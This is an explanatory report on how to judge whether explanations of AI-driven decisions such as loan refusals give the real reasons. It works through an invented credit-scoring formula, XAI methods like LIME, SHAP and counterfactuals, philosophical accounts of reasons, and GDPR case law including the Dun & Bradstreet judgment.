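# How to tell whether an explanation of an AI decision gives the real reasons

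## What an explanation of an AI decision contains

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why an automated or partly automated system produced a particular result. Lenders, employers and public agencies give these accounts to people they turn down, and auditors and courts also ask for them. The field that develops methods for producing them is called explainable AI, or XAI. The need for explanations predates the term. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a significant explanation component, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025). By 2024 the methods were in ordinary commercial use. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey the Bank of England ran jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms reported using AI. Of those, 81% used some explainability method, according to a law firm's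 summary, Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*.

An explanation can be true and lawful and still tell its reader very little. Suppose a lender refuses a loan and gives the reason as "length of residence". *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the US rule about credit refusals, allows this wording. The lender need not write "too short a period of residence", because it does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The applicant can probably guess that her residence was too short, but she cannot tell how long would have been enough or how much it mattered. Congress had hoped consumers would learn more than the commentary requires. The legislative history of the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, quoted at the start of Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced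 Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, includes the word "short" in its example of what consumers should benefit from knowing, "their short residence in the area".

### The parts of a decision system

An invented lender makes the parts of such a system easy to see. It scores every applicant with one formula:

Score = 40 + 0.5·I − 0.4·U − 12·P

Here I is monthly income in hundreds of euros, U is the percentage of available credit in use, and P is 1 if the applicant's postcode is on a list of places with many defaults and 0 otherwise. The lender approves a score of 32 or more. One applicant earns €2,400 a month (I = 24), uses 35% of her available credit (U = 35) and lives in a listed postcode (P = 1). Her score is 40 + 12 − 14 − 12 = 26, so the lender refuses her. Its letter gives two reasons, her use of credit and her income.

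An explanation may be about any of the steps between her application and that letter. The input data are her three numbers, and an explanation of them would give the source of the 35% and the date of the postcode list. The model is the formula, including its choice of factors and weights. The score is the model's output for her. The threshold is the lender's policy, and with a pass mark of 25, the same model and score would have got her the loan. A loan officer may then confirm or overturn the result. Finally, a person or a template produces the letter from whatever information remains from the earlier steps.

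The common technical methods explain the model's output, but something else may have caused the refusal. Martens and colleagues note that an AI system can contain several models, along with decision logic that turns predictions into actions and business rules such as blacklists. Under the CFPB commentary, if an applicant passes the scoring stage and a person then refuses her, the stated reasons must come from what that person reviewed, even if the score used the same factors. The creditor must also disclose a bankruptcy that triggered an automatic refusal.

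The human step is the hardest to describe honestly. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For the decision, they ask whether the person who adopted the recommendation exercised "a judgement or a reflex". In their example, one reviewer handles about three hundred proposals a day from a loan-servicing system. At that rate, the reviewer may well sign off on proposals without contributing any reasons, and an explanation that presents the review as a separate assessment would be misleading.

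Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. None of the parts described above explains the second. People in a listed postcode may default more often on average without this applicant being a worse risk than her neighbour across the boundary. An explanation of the decision shows how the system used her postcode, but it does not establish that the postcode causes default.

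### The main kinds of explanation

Most current methods are *post-hoc*, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after the model's decision. The most common family is *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for its share in the result.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that explains a single decision without access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs each through the model, gives more weight to copies close to the original, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. When they tried LIME on a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, it showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word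 appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. However, the linear formula describes the model only near the one case. If the model is highly non-linear even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses a method from game theory to divide a prediction among the model's inputs. It starts from a base value, which is the model's average prediction when none of the person's details are known. It then adds the details one at a time and records how far each moves the expected prediction. The order can matter, so each input's share is its average effect over all possible orders. The shares and the base value add up to the actual prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the total does this while also meeting two other conditions: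 a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model raises that input's contribution.

For a linear formula with independent inputs, the calculation simplifies to an input's weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value. The result is that input's share. This calculation is enough for the invented case. The reference is the average approved applicant, who earns €2,800, uses 30% of available credit, lives outside the listed postcodes and scores 42.

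| Factor | Refused applicant | Average approved applicant | Weight | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (hundreds of euros) | 24 | 28 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Credit in use (%) | 35 | 30 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Listed postcode | 1 | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| Total score | 26 | 42 | | −16 |

The letter omits the postcode, which accounts for 12 of the 16 points. In the United States this would break the rule, since the CFPB commentary forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. Under one method the commentary accepts, which works much like the table, the creditor chooses the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average.

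The table has two limits. First, its numbers depend on the reference group. If a quarter of the people in that group lived in listed postcodes, the postcode's share would be 9 points instead of 12. Second, the table breaks down the 16-point gap between this applicant and a typical approved applicant, but this applicant needed only 6 more points to pass.

A *counterfactual explanation* states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan at £45,000. The paper's definition holds every other variable constant. The explanation doesn't have to describe the model's internal logic, which is much of its appeal to lenders with trade secrets. Several counterfactuals can be true at once. The invented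 applicant would have passed with an income of €3,600, with 20% of her credit in use, or with an unlisted postcode, which would have given her a score of 38.

Wachter and colleagues accept this and suggest that giving several counterfactuals will often help, because the smallest change is not always the most useful one and some things about a person are hard to change. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, but one explanation may not serve all three aims. If a lender disclosed only the counterfactual about credit use, it would be telling the truth and the applicant could act on it, but she would not know to contest the use of her postcode.

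*Rule-based* explanations give an if-then condition that is enough to produce the result. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, search for rules under which the model gives the same answer at least 95% of the time while the other inputs vary, and among those they prefer the rule that covers the most cases. They applied the method to a model of 400 decision trees that predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. One rule was a FICO score (the standard US credit score) of 649 or less. An advantage over attribution is that the reader knows which cases the rule applies to. The invented lender, for example, always refuses applicants who have an income of €2,400 or less, more than 20% of credit in use and a listed postcode. This rule includes the postcode but does not rank the three conditions. *Anchors* also warns that rules may grow longer for borderline cases,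 which include people who narrowly miss a loan.

Some models, such as the lender's formula, need no second procedure because a person can read them. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Darapaneni and colleagues recount computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that a *readable model* usually loses little accuracy in high-stakes settings, so anyone who wants an opaque one should have to justify it. The standard example is a readable model of deaths from pneumonia. Researchers found that it had learned a rule that asthma lowered the risk, because it had picked up the effect of the aggressive treatment hospitals gave asthmatic patients. An opaque model would have applied the same rule without anyone noticing.

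Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no reader can understand even a linear formula when hundreds of inputs contribute to it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that must be verified. Their example is attention, the weights a language model gives to the words in its input. Researchers treated these weights as showing the model's reasoning directly until later work cast doubt on that.

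Lastly, a language model that makes or recommends a decision can give reasons for it in ordinary prose, which is called a *self-explanation*. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read and produce, but it may not accurately describe the computation behind the decision.

### One decision or the whole system

An explanation can cover a single decision (*local*) or the system in general (*global*). Besold and Uckelman (2018) note in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* that an explanation given before the decision can normally describe only the general mechanism. For example, "We consider income, use of credit and postcode" is true of every applicant to the invented lender, so it doesn't explain what happened to a particular one. Local and global explanations can also differ. Postcode adds nothing to the gap between an applicant from an unlisted postcode and the average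 approved applicant, although moving to a listed postcode would lower that applicant's score by 12 points.

A person who has been refused usually needs the local explanation. Darapaneni and colleagues assign system documentation to regulators and auditors, the account of a particular result to the affected person or whoever hears the complaint, and aggregate outcomes to the public and policy-makers. This division is sensible, but the other levels matter to the applicant too. If the lender refuses nearly everybody from the listed postcodes, the pattern will be visible in the aggregate figures but not in any single letter.

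### Disclosure and transparency

This report uses two working definitions, neither standard in the literature, to separate what the lender tells the applicant from what the applicant then knows. *Formal disclosure* is a statement that contains the items a rule lists, regardless of what the reader learns from it. *Epistemic transparency* means that the recipient, having read the explanation, knows what made the difference to the decision. Anyone can check for formal disclosure by comparing the letter with the rule, but checking for epistemic transparency requires finding out what the recipient knows.

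Besold and Uckelman give an extreme example of a reason that often fails as an explanation. "The algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason why the bank refused a loan, but it is often no more of an explanation than telling a child "because I said so" when she asks why she can't have a second piece of candy. They say a reason becomes an explanation when it is relevant to what the person wanted to know, lets her act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. They leave open how much truth is required. Epistemic transparency is a stricter standard, because nobody can know that something made the difference if it did not.

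They also conclude that no one can decide for someone else whether something counts as an explanation. That may go too far, since a lender can find out what most applicants will understand. But specialists are a poor guide to what those applicants will understand. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of explanations under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, found that the output of explainable AI (XAI) methods is generally so technical that even a legal expert can struggle with it.

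### Faithfulness and plausibility

A person can fully understand an explanation that is wrong about the system. Jacovi and Goldberg use *plausibility* for how convincing an explanation is to people and *faithfulness* for how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other. They describe a text generator trained on human-written explanations, which learns to produce what people find convincing, with no guarantee that any of it is faithful. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and imagine a judge who reads one next to a prediction of reoffending and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

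People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it closely. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. No one can measure faithfulness directly either. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring it as an open problem and says that researchers rely on indirect tests whose results can vary across tasks and models.

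Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Every explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or group of cases. This standard is reasonable, but it lets the explainer choose what to leave out. Martens and colleagues distinguish two ways a credit explanation can go wrong. A lender may cite "employment stability" when the model does not use it, which is unfaithful. In what they call cherry-picking, the lender instead chooses, from several correct explanations, the one that omits the embarrassing factor.

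The letter in the loan case is closer to cherry-picking. It is highly plausible because most people expect a lender to care about income and debt. Neither reason is false, since both factors lowered the applicant's score, but together they account for only 4 of the 16 points. If she brought her income and use of credit to the level of the average approved applicant, she would score 30, and the lender would refuse her again.

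## What counts as the reason for a decision

The lender's letter gave true reasons for the refusal, but not *the* reasons. Philosophers use the word "reason" for several things, and an explanation can be right about one and wrong about another.

### Causes, motivating reasons and normative reasons

Suppose the applicant paid off part of a credit card the day after the credit bureau recorded her balances. If the bureau had recorded them a day later, it would have shown 20% of her credit in use instead of 35%, and her score would have been 32, enough for the loan. The date of the record is therefore a *cause* of the refusal, but nobody would give it as a reason, because it has no bearing on whether she should have the loan.

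A *motivating reason* is a consideration on which someone acts. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of the action. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who eats spinach because she believes it is a good source of iron. That is her motivating reason, but it is not a normative reason, because spinach is not a good source of iron. Similarly, if the postcode list is out of date and defaults in the loan applicant's area have since fallen, her postcode still lowered her score, but it gives the lender no good reason to refuse her. A good reason would be that she is unlikely to keep up the repayments, but the formula contains only three figures that the lender treats as signs of this.

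Motivating reasons also differ from other facts that explain an action. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes an example from the philosopher Maria Alvarez, in which John punches Peter because Peter has betrayed him. John's knowledge of the betrayal helps explain the punch, but his motivating reason is the betrayal itself, a fact about Peter. In the loan case, "the postcode field contained a 1" and "she lives in a listed postcode" both explain the refusal. An engineer looking for a fault might want the first explanation, but the applicant needs the second because she can dispute it or ask why it should matter.

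*Making AI Intelligible* also points out that people need to know what a system's output means before they can ask for the reason behind it. A score of 26 might mean that the applicant is likely to default, or that a loan to her would earn too little. Evidence for one claim may not support the other, so if her letter gives only "insufficient score", she doesn't know which claim to argue against.

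### Whose reasons?

Several people had reasons for choices that contributed to the refusal. The designers put the postcode list into the formula, perhaps because it predicted defaults in past data, but they never considered this applicant. The lender's managers chose a pass mark of 32, presumably based on the losses they will accept. A loan officer may have looked at the file. People disagree about whether the formula itself has reasons.

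When a person acts on an AI system's recommendation, that person's reasons may reveal very little about why the decision was made. Baum and colleagues describe Herbert, a human resources manager who rejects April, a Black applicant, because an accredited hiring system recommends it. The system makes this recommendation because of her race and gender, but Herbert has good grounds to believe it has no such bias. His motivating reason is the recommendation, so he could report this honestly and April would still learn nothing about why she was rejected.

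Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that people need to be able to explain the final decision. An opaque system may support them as long as they can explain the decision without referring to the system. He would therefore avoid uses in which the system largely replaces human decision-making and people only check its outputs. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, likewise describes the current aim as enabling people who use AI to explain the decisions they base on it.

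This is a reasonable standard when a person really makes the decision, but that needs evidence. Two experiments that Buijsman reports had opposite results. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the output of a system that was 86% accurate and could change their answers. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, and their accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 55.5% for people without the system. In the other, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with the help of AI. Those with an 85% accurate system spent less time, made fewer clicks and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. The people in the first experiment mostly acted on their own reasons, while many of the recruiters with the better system probably had fewer reasons of their own to report.

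If a loan officer confirms the refusal of every applicant who scores below 32, the grounds for refusal are in the formula and the pass mark. A lender therefore cannot identify the grounds by looking at who signs the letter.

### The dispute over reason explanations

Baum and colleagues hold that someone in Herbert's position needs the system's reasons as well as his own. They argue that if a fully automated system discriminates in a way that nobody could have foreseen, there may be nobody to blame, so a person should often make the final decision. But that person is morally responsible only for what he is in a position to know he is doing. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination.

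They then change the case so that Herbert and the system disagree. He has put April among his top three candidates for good but inconclusive reasons, including her grades at Yale and her work experience abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon move on to better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so either choice would be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues accept that he could sometimes go by past performance, but his record and the system's may be equally good, and it is hard to establish which has picked the best applicants. He also can't dismiss disagreements as rare, because if he follows the system only when he already agrees with it, it adds nothing to his decision.

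To resolve the disagreement, Herbert needs to know which facts the system relied on, whether each counted for or against April, and how strongly. He may not learn this from a counterfactual. Imagine that April got into Yale after her mother bribed the school, and that the system would have recommended her if there had been no bribe. The bribe may have counted against her directly, as evidence of poor moral character. Or it may only have canceled the credit she would otherwise have received for a Yale degree. Herbert might agree with one of these reasons and not the other.

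A motivating reason is ordinarily something that the agent sees as counting in favour of an action. Applying the term to an AI system requires a looser definition, so Baum and colleagues drop the requirement of awareness and use it for information that plays a certain role in determining the output. By this definition, the applicant's listed postcode is one of the invented formula's reasons. Nobody can read off a neural network's reasons in this way. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler system that gives more or less the same recommendations for similar cases, much as LIME does, and attributing reasons to the simpler system. They add that people's accounts of their own actions are also approximations of something far more complex.

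The substitute system is the weakest part of the proposal, because two systems can agree on nearly every case while using different information. If almost everyone in the listed postcodes also had a low income, a substitute that used only income would reproduce most of the lender's decisions but miss the postcode. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli (2020) is willing to accept this kind of loss, and defends explanations that people can interpret even when they are not faithful to how a network computes its predictions. He argues that the kind of explanation people give for one another's actions is often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, provided that it tracks the system's behaviour. Such an explanation may be good enough to predict most refusals, but it doesn't help an applicant whose complaint is about the factor the substitute missed.

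Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects both proposals. Philosophers have two main families of views about how reason explanations work, and Graff argues that neither applies to explainable AI:

- On the causal or dispositional view, reasons explain an action through the agent's causal states or dispositions. These must somehow include an attitude that the consideration favours the action, and it is unclear how anything in a black-box model could ground such an attitude.
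- On the interpretative view, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives it must be able to answer questions about why the decision-maker thought the action worth taking, which assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Black-box models do not meet this requirement, and neither do the methods for explaining them.

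Graff concludes that causal explanations are a better model for what these methods produce, and warns that talk of reasons may give users false expectations and lead them to rely on the system too much.

Graff seems right about the invented formula. Herbert can explain why a bribe should matter, but anyone who wants to know why a listed postcode should lower a score by 12 points has to ask the formula's designers. It is less clear how much this weakens Baum and colleagues' definition, which never required the system to have a view about what should matter. Both sides want an explanation to identify what actually contributed to the output, and in practice they differ mostly over wording. "Your postcode lowered your score by 12 points" is a true causal statement. The lender should write "We were concerned about your area" only if somebody had that concern.

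### Numerical reasons inside a network

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb look for reasons for belief, such as grounds for thinking that an image shows a 3, rather than reasons for action. They compute how strongly each neuron in a network supports a given proposition.

They begin by choosing a set of sample cases and recording how active the neuron is on each. This list of activations is the neuron's *reasons vector*. They then give the cases starting probabilities, for example the same one for every case, multiply each probability by *e* raised to the neuron's activation on that case, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The cases on which the neuron is most active gain probability. The last step compares the odds of the proposition before and after this update:

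Strength = ½ · ln (odds after ÷ odds before)

In an example with four past borrowers, two defaulted, and a neuron has an activation of 1 for those two and 0 for the others. The odds that a borrower picked from this group defaulted start at 1 to 1 and rise to *e* to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of *e* is 1, so the neuron supports "this borrower defaulted" with a strength of ½. A negative strength would mean the neuron counts against the proposition. For a group of neurons, Hornischer and Leitgeb add the neurons' vectors. One neuron can support several propositions at once, which suits real networks, where a single neuron often responds to more than one concept.

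They tried the method on LeNet, a classic small network for reading handwritten digits, after training it to more than 99% accuracy. The strengths were fairly low in the early layers and higher in the later ones. To check whether the strengths matched the network's behaviour, they took images of a given digit, found the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit, and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. The network stopped recognising the digit every time, for every digit except 1. A disturbance that large might spoil the answer anyway, so their reverse test is more informative. They took images of other digits and altered the 20 neurons that most strongly supported a chosen digit, counting a success only if the network now gave that digit. This worked about 60% of the time, except with 3, 4 and 9.

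These results are good evidence that the strengths pick out neurons that matter to the output, but they do not show what those neurons respond to. If low incomes and listed postcodes go together in the sample, a neuron that responds only to postcode will also appear to support "this person has a low income". To tell which one the neuron responds to, someone would have to change one input and keep the other fixed. The method also does not answer Graff's objection, since a number for how strongly a neuron supports a belief is not an attitude towards lending. Even an excellent reason to believe that a borrower may default is a reason to refuse her only when combined with the lender's view of how much risk is acceptable.

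### The double-standard argument

People may also be unable to give the real reasons for their decisions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and instead cite whatever cause seems plausible. In later experiments on "choice blindness", participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the swap, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

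Some philosophers think it is a double standard to demand a full and accurate causal account from an AI system but accept a plausible after-the-fact account from a person. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the equal opacity argument and replies that it leaves out how people act after they give a reason. If a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience and then hires someone with just as little, others will criticise her for inconsistency, so she tends to act in line with what she said. Even if her stated reason was inaccurate about the first decision, it becomes a better guide to later ones.

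Peters finds some support for this in the choice-blindness research. When participants who had received the wrong photograph chose between the same faces again, they picked the face they had defended over the one they had originally preferred. In another experiment, researchers misled people about their own ratings of a political statement. The resulting change in attitude was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

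A person who wrongly cites age as the reason for a decision could start to decide by age, but an explanation program does not change the model it explains. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and an explanation program that attributes its predictions to age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until somebody corrects it.

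This answers the equal opacity argument, since that argument claims that human decisions are never more transparent than AI decisions. It offers less to someone who has already been refused, because she wants to contest a past decision, and Peters accepts that a commitment cannot change what caused it. The evidence that people generally keep to their stated reasons is also weaker than it seems. Peters infers that they do because complaints about inconsistency are rare, but a refused applicant sees one letter and has no other files to compare it with. He also knows of no study that directly compares how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

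The idea of commitment is still useful for examining the lender's letter. If the lender committed itself to the two reasons it gave and took the postcode out of its formula, the applicant would score 38 and get the loan, so those two reasons alone would not have led to the refusal.

The double-standard argument has a simpler problem. If people are unreliable about their own reasons, that is a reason to check people more carefully, but it doesn't make an inaccurate account of a model any more useful. A model is also easier to check, because the lender can run the same application again with a different postcode and see whether the decision changes. A loan officer who has already seen the file can't judge it afresh.

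None of this means an explanation has to be complete. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that explainable AI can supply public reasons that justify an opaque system's outputs, and notes that some uncertainty is unavoidable in human science too.

### Justifying the decision instead

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, propose giving up on motivating reasons for complex models. They think nobody can find out what these reasons are, and that methods such as LIME and SHAP, which are meant to reveal them, produce only rationalisations. They argue that people should instead ask for normative reasons, which show whether the decision was right. They write that what matters to the people affected is a right to a justification and "not a right to an explanation". They apply this to loans and hiring as well as to medicine.

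Babic and colleagues distinguish the reasons that explain a decision from the reasons that justify it. In their example, John gives blood because he wants to find out whether he has an infectious disease and knows that the transfusion service will test for it. This explains what he did, but his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk, so on balance he had more reason not to donate. They compare reviewing a decision to hearing an appeal in an American court, where the judge usually looks for legal errors and asks whether the stated reasons are sound, rather than trying to discover what really moved the trial judge. Similarly, if a patient is low in the queue for a kidney, reviewers would consider his need, his chances of a successful transplant and how he compares with the other patients, and ask whether the result fits society's moral commitments. Babic and colleagues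 want people to do this reasoning and are sceptical of attempts to automate it.

Part of this is clearly right. Müller likewise observes that someone who asks why their credit card application was rejected wants a justification in terms of reasons as well as an account of causes. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, report that the people affected ask both how an outcome came about and why it is right, and that answering the first question does not directly address whether the decision is legitimate. After reading a perfectly faithful letter that included the line "your postcode lowered your score by 12 points", the loan applicant would still ask whether a lender should treat people that way.

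A lender can write a good justification for refusing a loan even if it refused on other grounds. This is a problem for the view that a good justification makes it unnecessary to ask how the lender reached its decision. On that view, how the lender reached a correct refusal doesn't matter, and trying to justify a wrong one will expose the mistake.

For example, the lender could write, "We do not lend to people who earn less than €2,500 a month and use more than a third of their credit." The lender does not apply this standard, although it is reasonable and the applicant fails to meet it. Her neighbour across the postcode boundary has the same income and credit use, but scores 38 and gets the loan. A loan officer who reads one file at a time could approve every such letter in good conscience. The lender could use a language model to draft these letters as fast as it refuses applicants.

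Babic and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers can generate false justifications, but reply that the requirement still forces them to say something others can scrutinise. They also want the overall pattern of outcomes to be scrutinised, which would probably expose the postcode rule if somebody compared applicants with similar finances. This is a good answer for an auditor who has the records, but not for the applicant, who has only her letter.

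Two of their own examples suggest that the actual grounds matter more than they allow. They accept in a footnote that evidence of a bribe to the trial judge would be relevant on appeal. They also describe a simple, transparent system for allocating organs that is fair except that it penalises patients who drive red sports cars. They use it to show that understanding a system is not enough for trust, since anyone who learned of the rule would trust it less. But people can object to the rule only if they know about it, and a justification of one patient's place in the queue could truthfully cite medical need and chances of survival without mentioning cars.

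A justification is therefore worth having when it defends the actual reasons for the decision. The applicant can't ask the lender to defend using her postcode unless she knows that it did.

### Three conditions

A person can check whether an explanation meets three conditions without settling whether models have reasons in the full sense. Meeting them would not show that the decision was right, but it would give the recipient the actual grounds for the decision to argue about.

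*The stated factor made a difference.* The basic check is to change that factor, hold the others fixed and see whether the decision changes. Both of the letter's reasons pass if the change is large enough, but neither passes if the factor is moved only to the average approved applicant's level. A claim that a factor made a difference is therefore incomplete without the size of the change. Changing only one factor at a time can also miss factors that contributed to the decision. An applicant with the same income and postcode who uses 60% of her credit scores 16. Cutting her use to 30% or moving to an unlisted postcode would each add 12 points, but the lender would still refuse her at 28. With both changes she would score 40 and get the loan.

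*The explanation omits no reason that outweighs the ones it includes.* Baum and colleagues allow a reason explanation to give only one or a few reasons, because people do the same, but these must be the most significant ones. The lender's letter fails here because the postcode it omits outweighs both of the factors it includes.

*The recipient can draw correct conclusions from it.* This depends partly on what she believed beforehand. Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, base their definition on counterfactuals but argue that it must also take account of the listener's prior beliefs about each fact that an explanation could offer. The loan applicant already expects a lender to look at income and debt but has probably never heard of the postcode list, so she would learn most from being told about the postcode. From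 the current letter, she would naturally but wrongly conclude that the lender would also refuse a neighbour with the same finances. The whole formula would leave nothing out, but it would still fail this condition if she could not work out from it what to change or dispute.

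## What the law requires an explanation to say

A loan applicant's right to an explanation depends on where she lives, what she applied for and how much of the decision a person made. In the European Union, data protection law, consumer credit law and the AI Act each contain a separate right. In the United States, the main rule applies only to credit and dates from the 1970s. The rules differ on whether the lender has to state the factors it really used and whether it has to explain them in a way the applicant can understand.

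### The GDPR and automated decisions

The GDPR binds controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. A controller may still automate such decisions if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human step in, to give their view and to contest the decision.

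The right to an explanation comes from Article 15(1)(h). Anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same information unprompted, and Article 12 requires clear and plain language.

The word "solely" left a gap, because many lenders buy a score from an outside agency and then make the decision themselves. The lender could tell a refused applicant that a person had decided, and the agency could say it had only supplied a number. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, closed much of this gap on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a case about a German credit agency. It ruled that the agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates how likely someone is to repay and a lender draws strongly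 on that figure. A Swiss legal commentary, CDBF's *Automated individual decision*, leaves this last condition out of its summary, although an agency whose score carries little weight with the lender falls outside the ruling.

The invented lender calculates its own score, so it cannot attribute the decision to an agency, but it could attribute it to a loan officer. European data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 guidelines that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Article 22 would therefore probably still apply if the officer confirmed every refusal below 32. If the officer seriously reconsidered each file, the applicant might lose her right under Article 15(1)(h), even though the score still weighed heavily against her.

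### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In the leading case on what the explanation must contain, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, identified as CK, a phone contract for €10 a month. It did so because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting" in it.

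In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in CK's favour, but she got nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, found that the agency had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing new since the ruling. CK took this to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data about CK that the agency had turned into factors;
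- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the agency had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores from the same calculation for the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the rest.

The agency had shown CK a score that indicated very good credit standing, yet the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. If that assessment did not come from the score she had seen, even a perfect explanation of the score would have explained the wrong result. This gave the Vienna court good reason to ask the Court of Justice whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can tell from it whether it is accurate.

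On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that a person in CK's position can require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR contained such a right, because the phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding on its own.

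The Court began with the word "meaningful". Some language versions of the GDPR use a word for "useful", others use one for "relevant" or "important", and the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the controller cannot choose the least demanding one. It then considered why people need the information. They have a right to contest an automated decision and to give their own view of it, and they cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

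The word "actually" means the explanation must be true as well as clear, so a clear account of some other calculation would not be enough. If the assessment the operator received differed from the result the agency had shown CK, the agency has to explain the difference and how it arrived at the assessment that led to the refusal.

The Court also held that a controller does not comply by sending a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from explaining it. The person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The corresponding paragraph of the provisional English judgment omits those words, but the duty to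 explain the procedure actually applied already seems to cover how the data were used.

For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and CDBF calls it a good method. However, the Court said only that a national court could accept it, so a lender can't assume that any counterfactual will be sufficient.

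The invented lender's letter would fail under this judgment. It mentions income and use of credit, and the applicant cannot discover from it that the lender also used her postcode. A letter along these lines would have a much better chance:

"We refused your application because your score was 26 and we lend at 32 or above. We used your monthly income, the share of your available credit that you use, and your postcode, which is on our list of areas with many defaults. The postcode took 12 points off your score. If it were not on the list, you would have scored 38 and we would have approved the loan. You would also have reached 32 with a monthly income of €3,600, or if you had been using 20% of your available credit."

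The outcome is less certain if the lender lists all three factors but gives a counterfactual only for the applicant's use of credit. She would know that the postcode had played a part but might assume it was a small one. The lender could argue that it had told her which data it used and how a change would have helped. The judgment does not settle the point, but the lender would probably not have explained the principles it actually applied, because the postcode alone was enough to turn an approval into a refusal.

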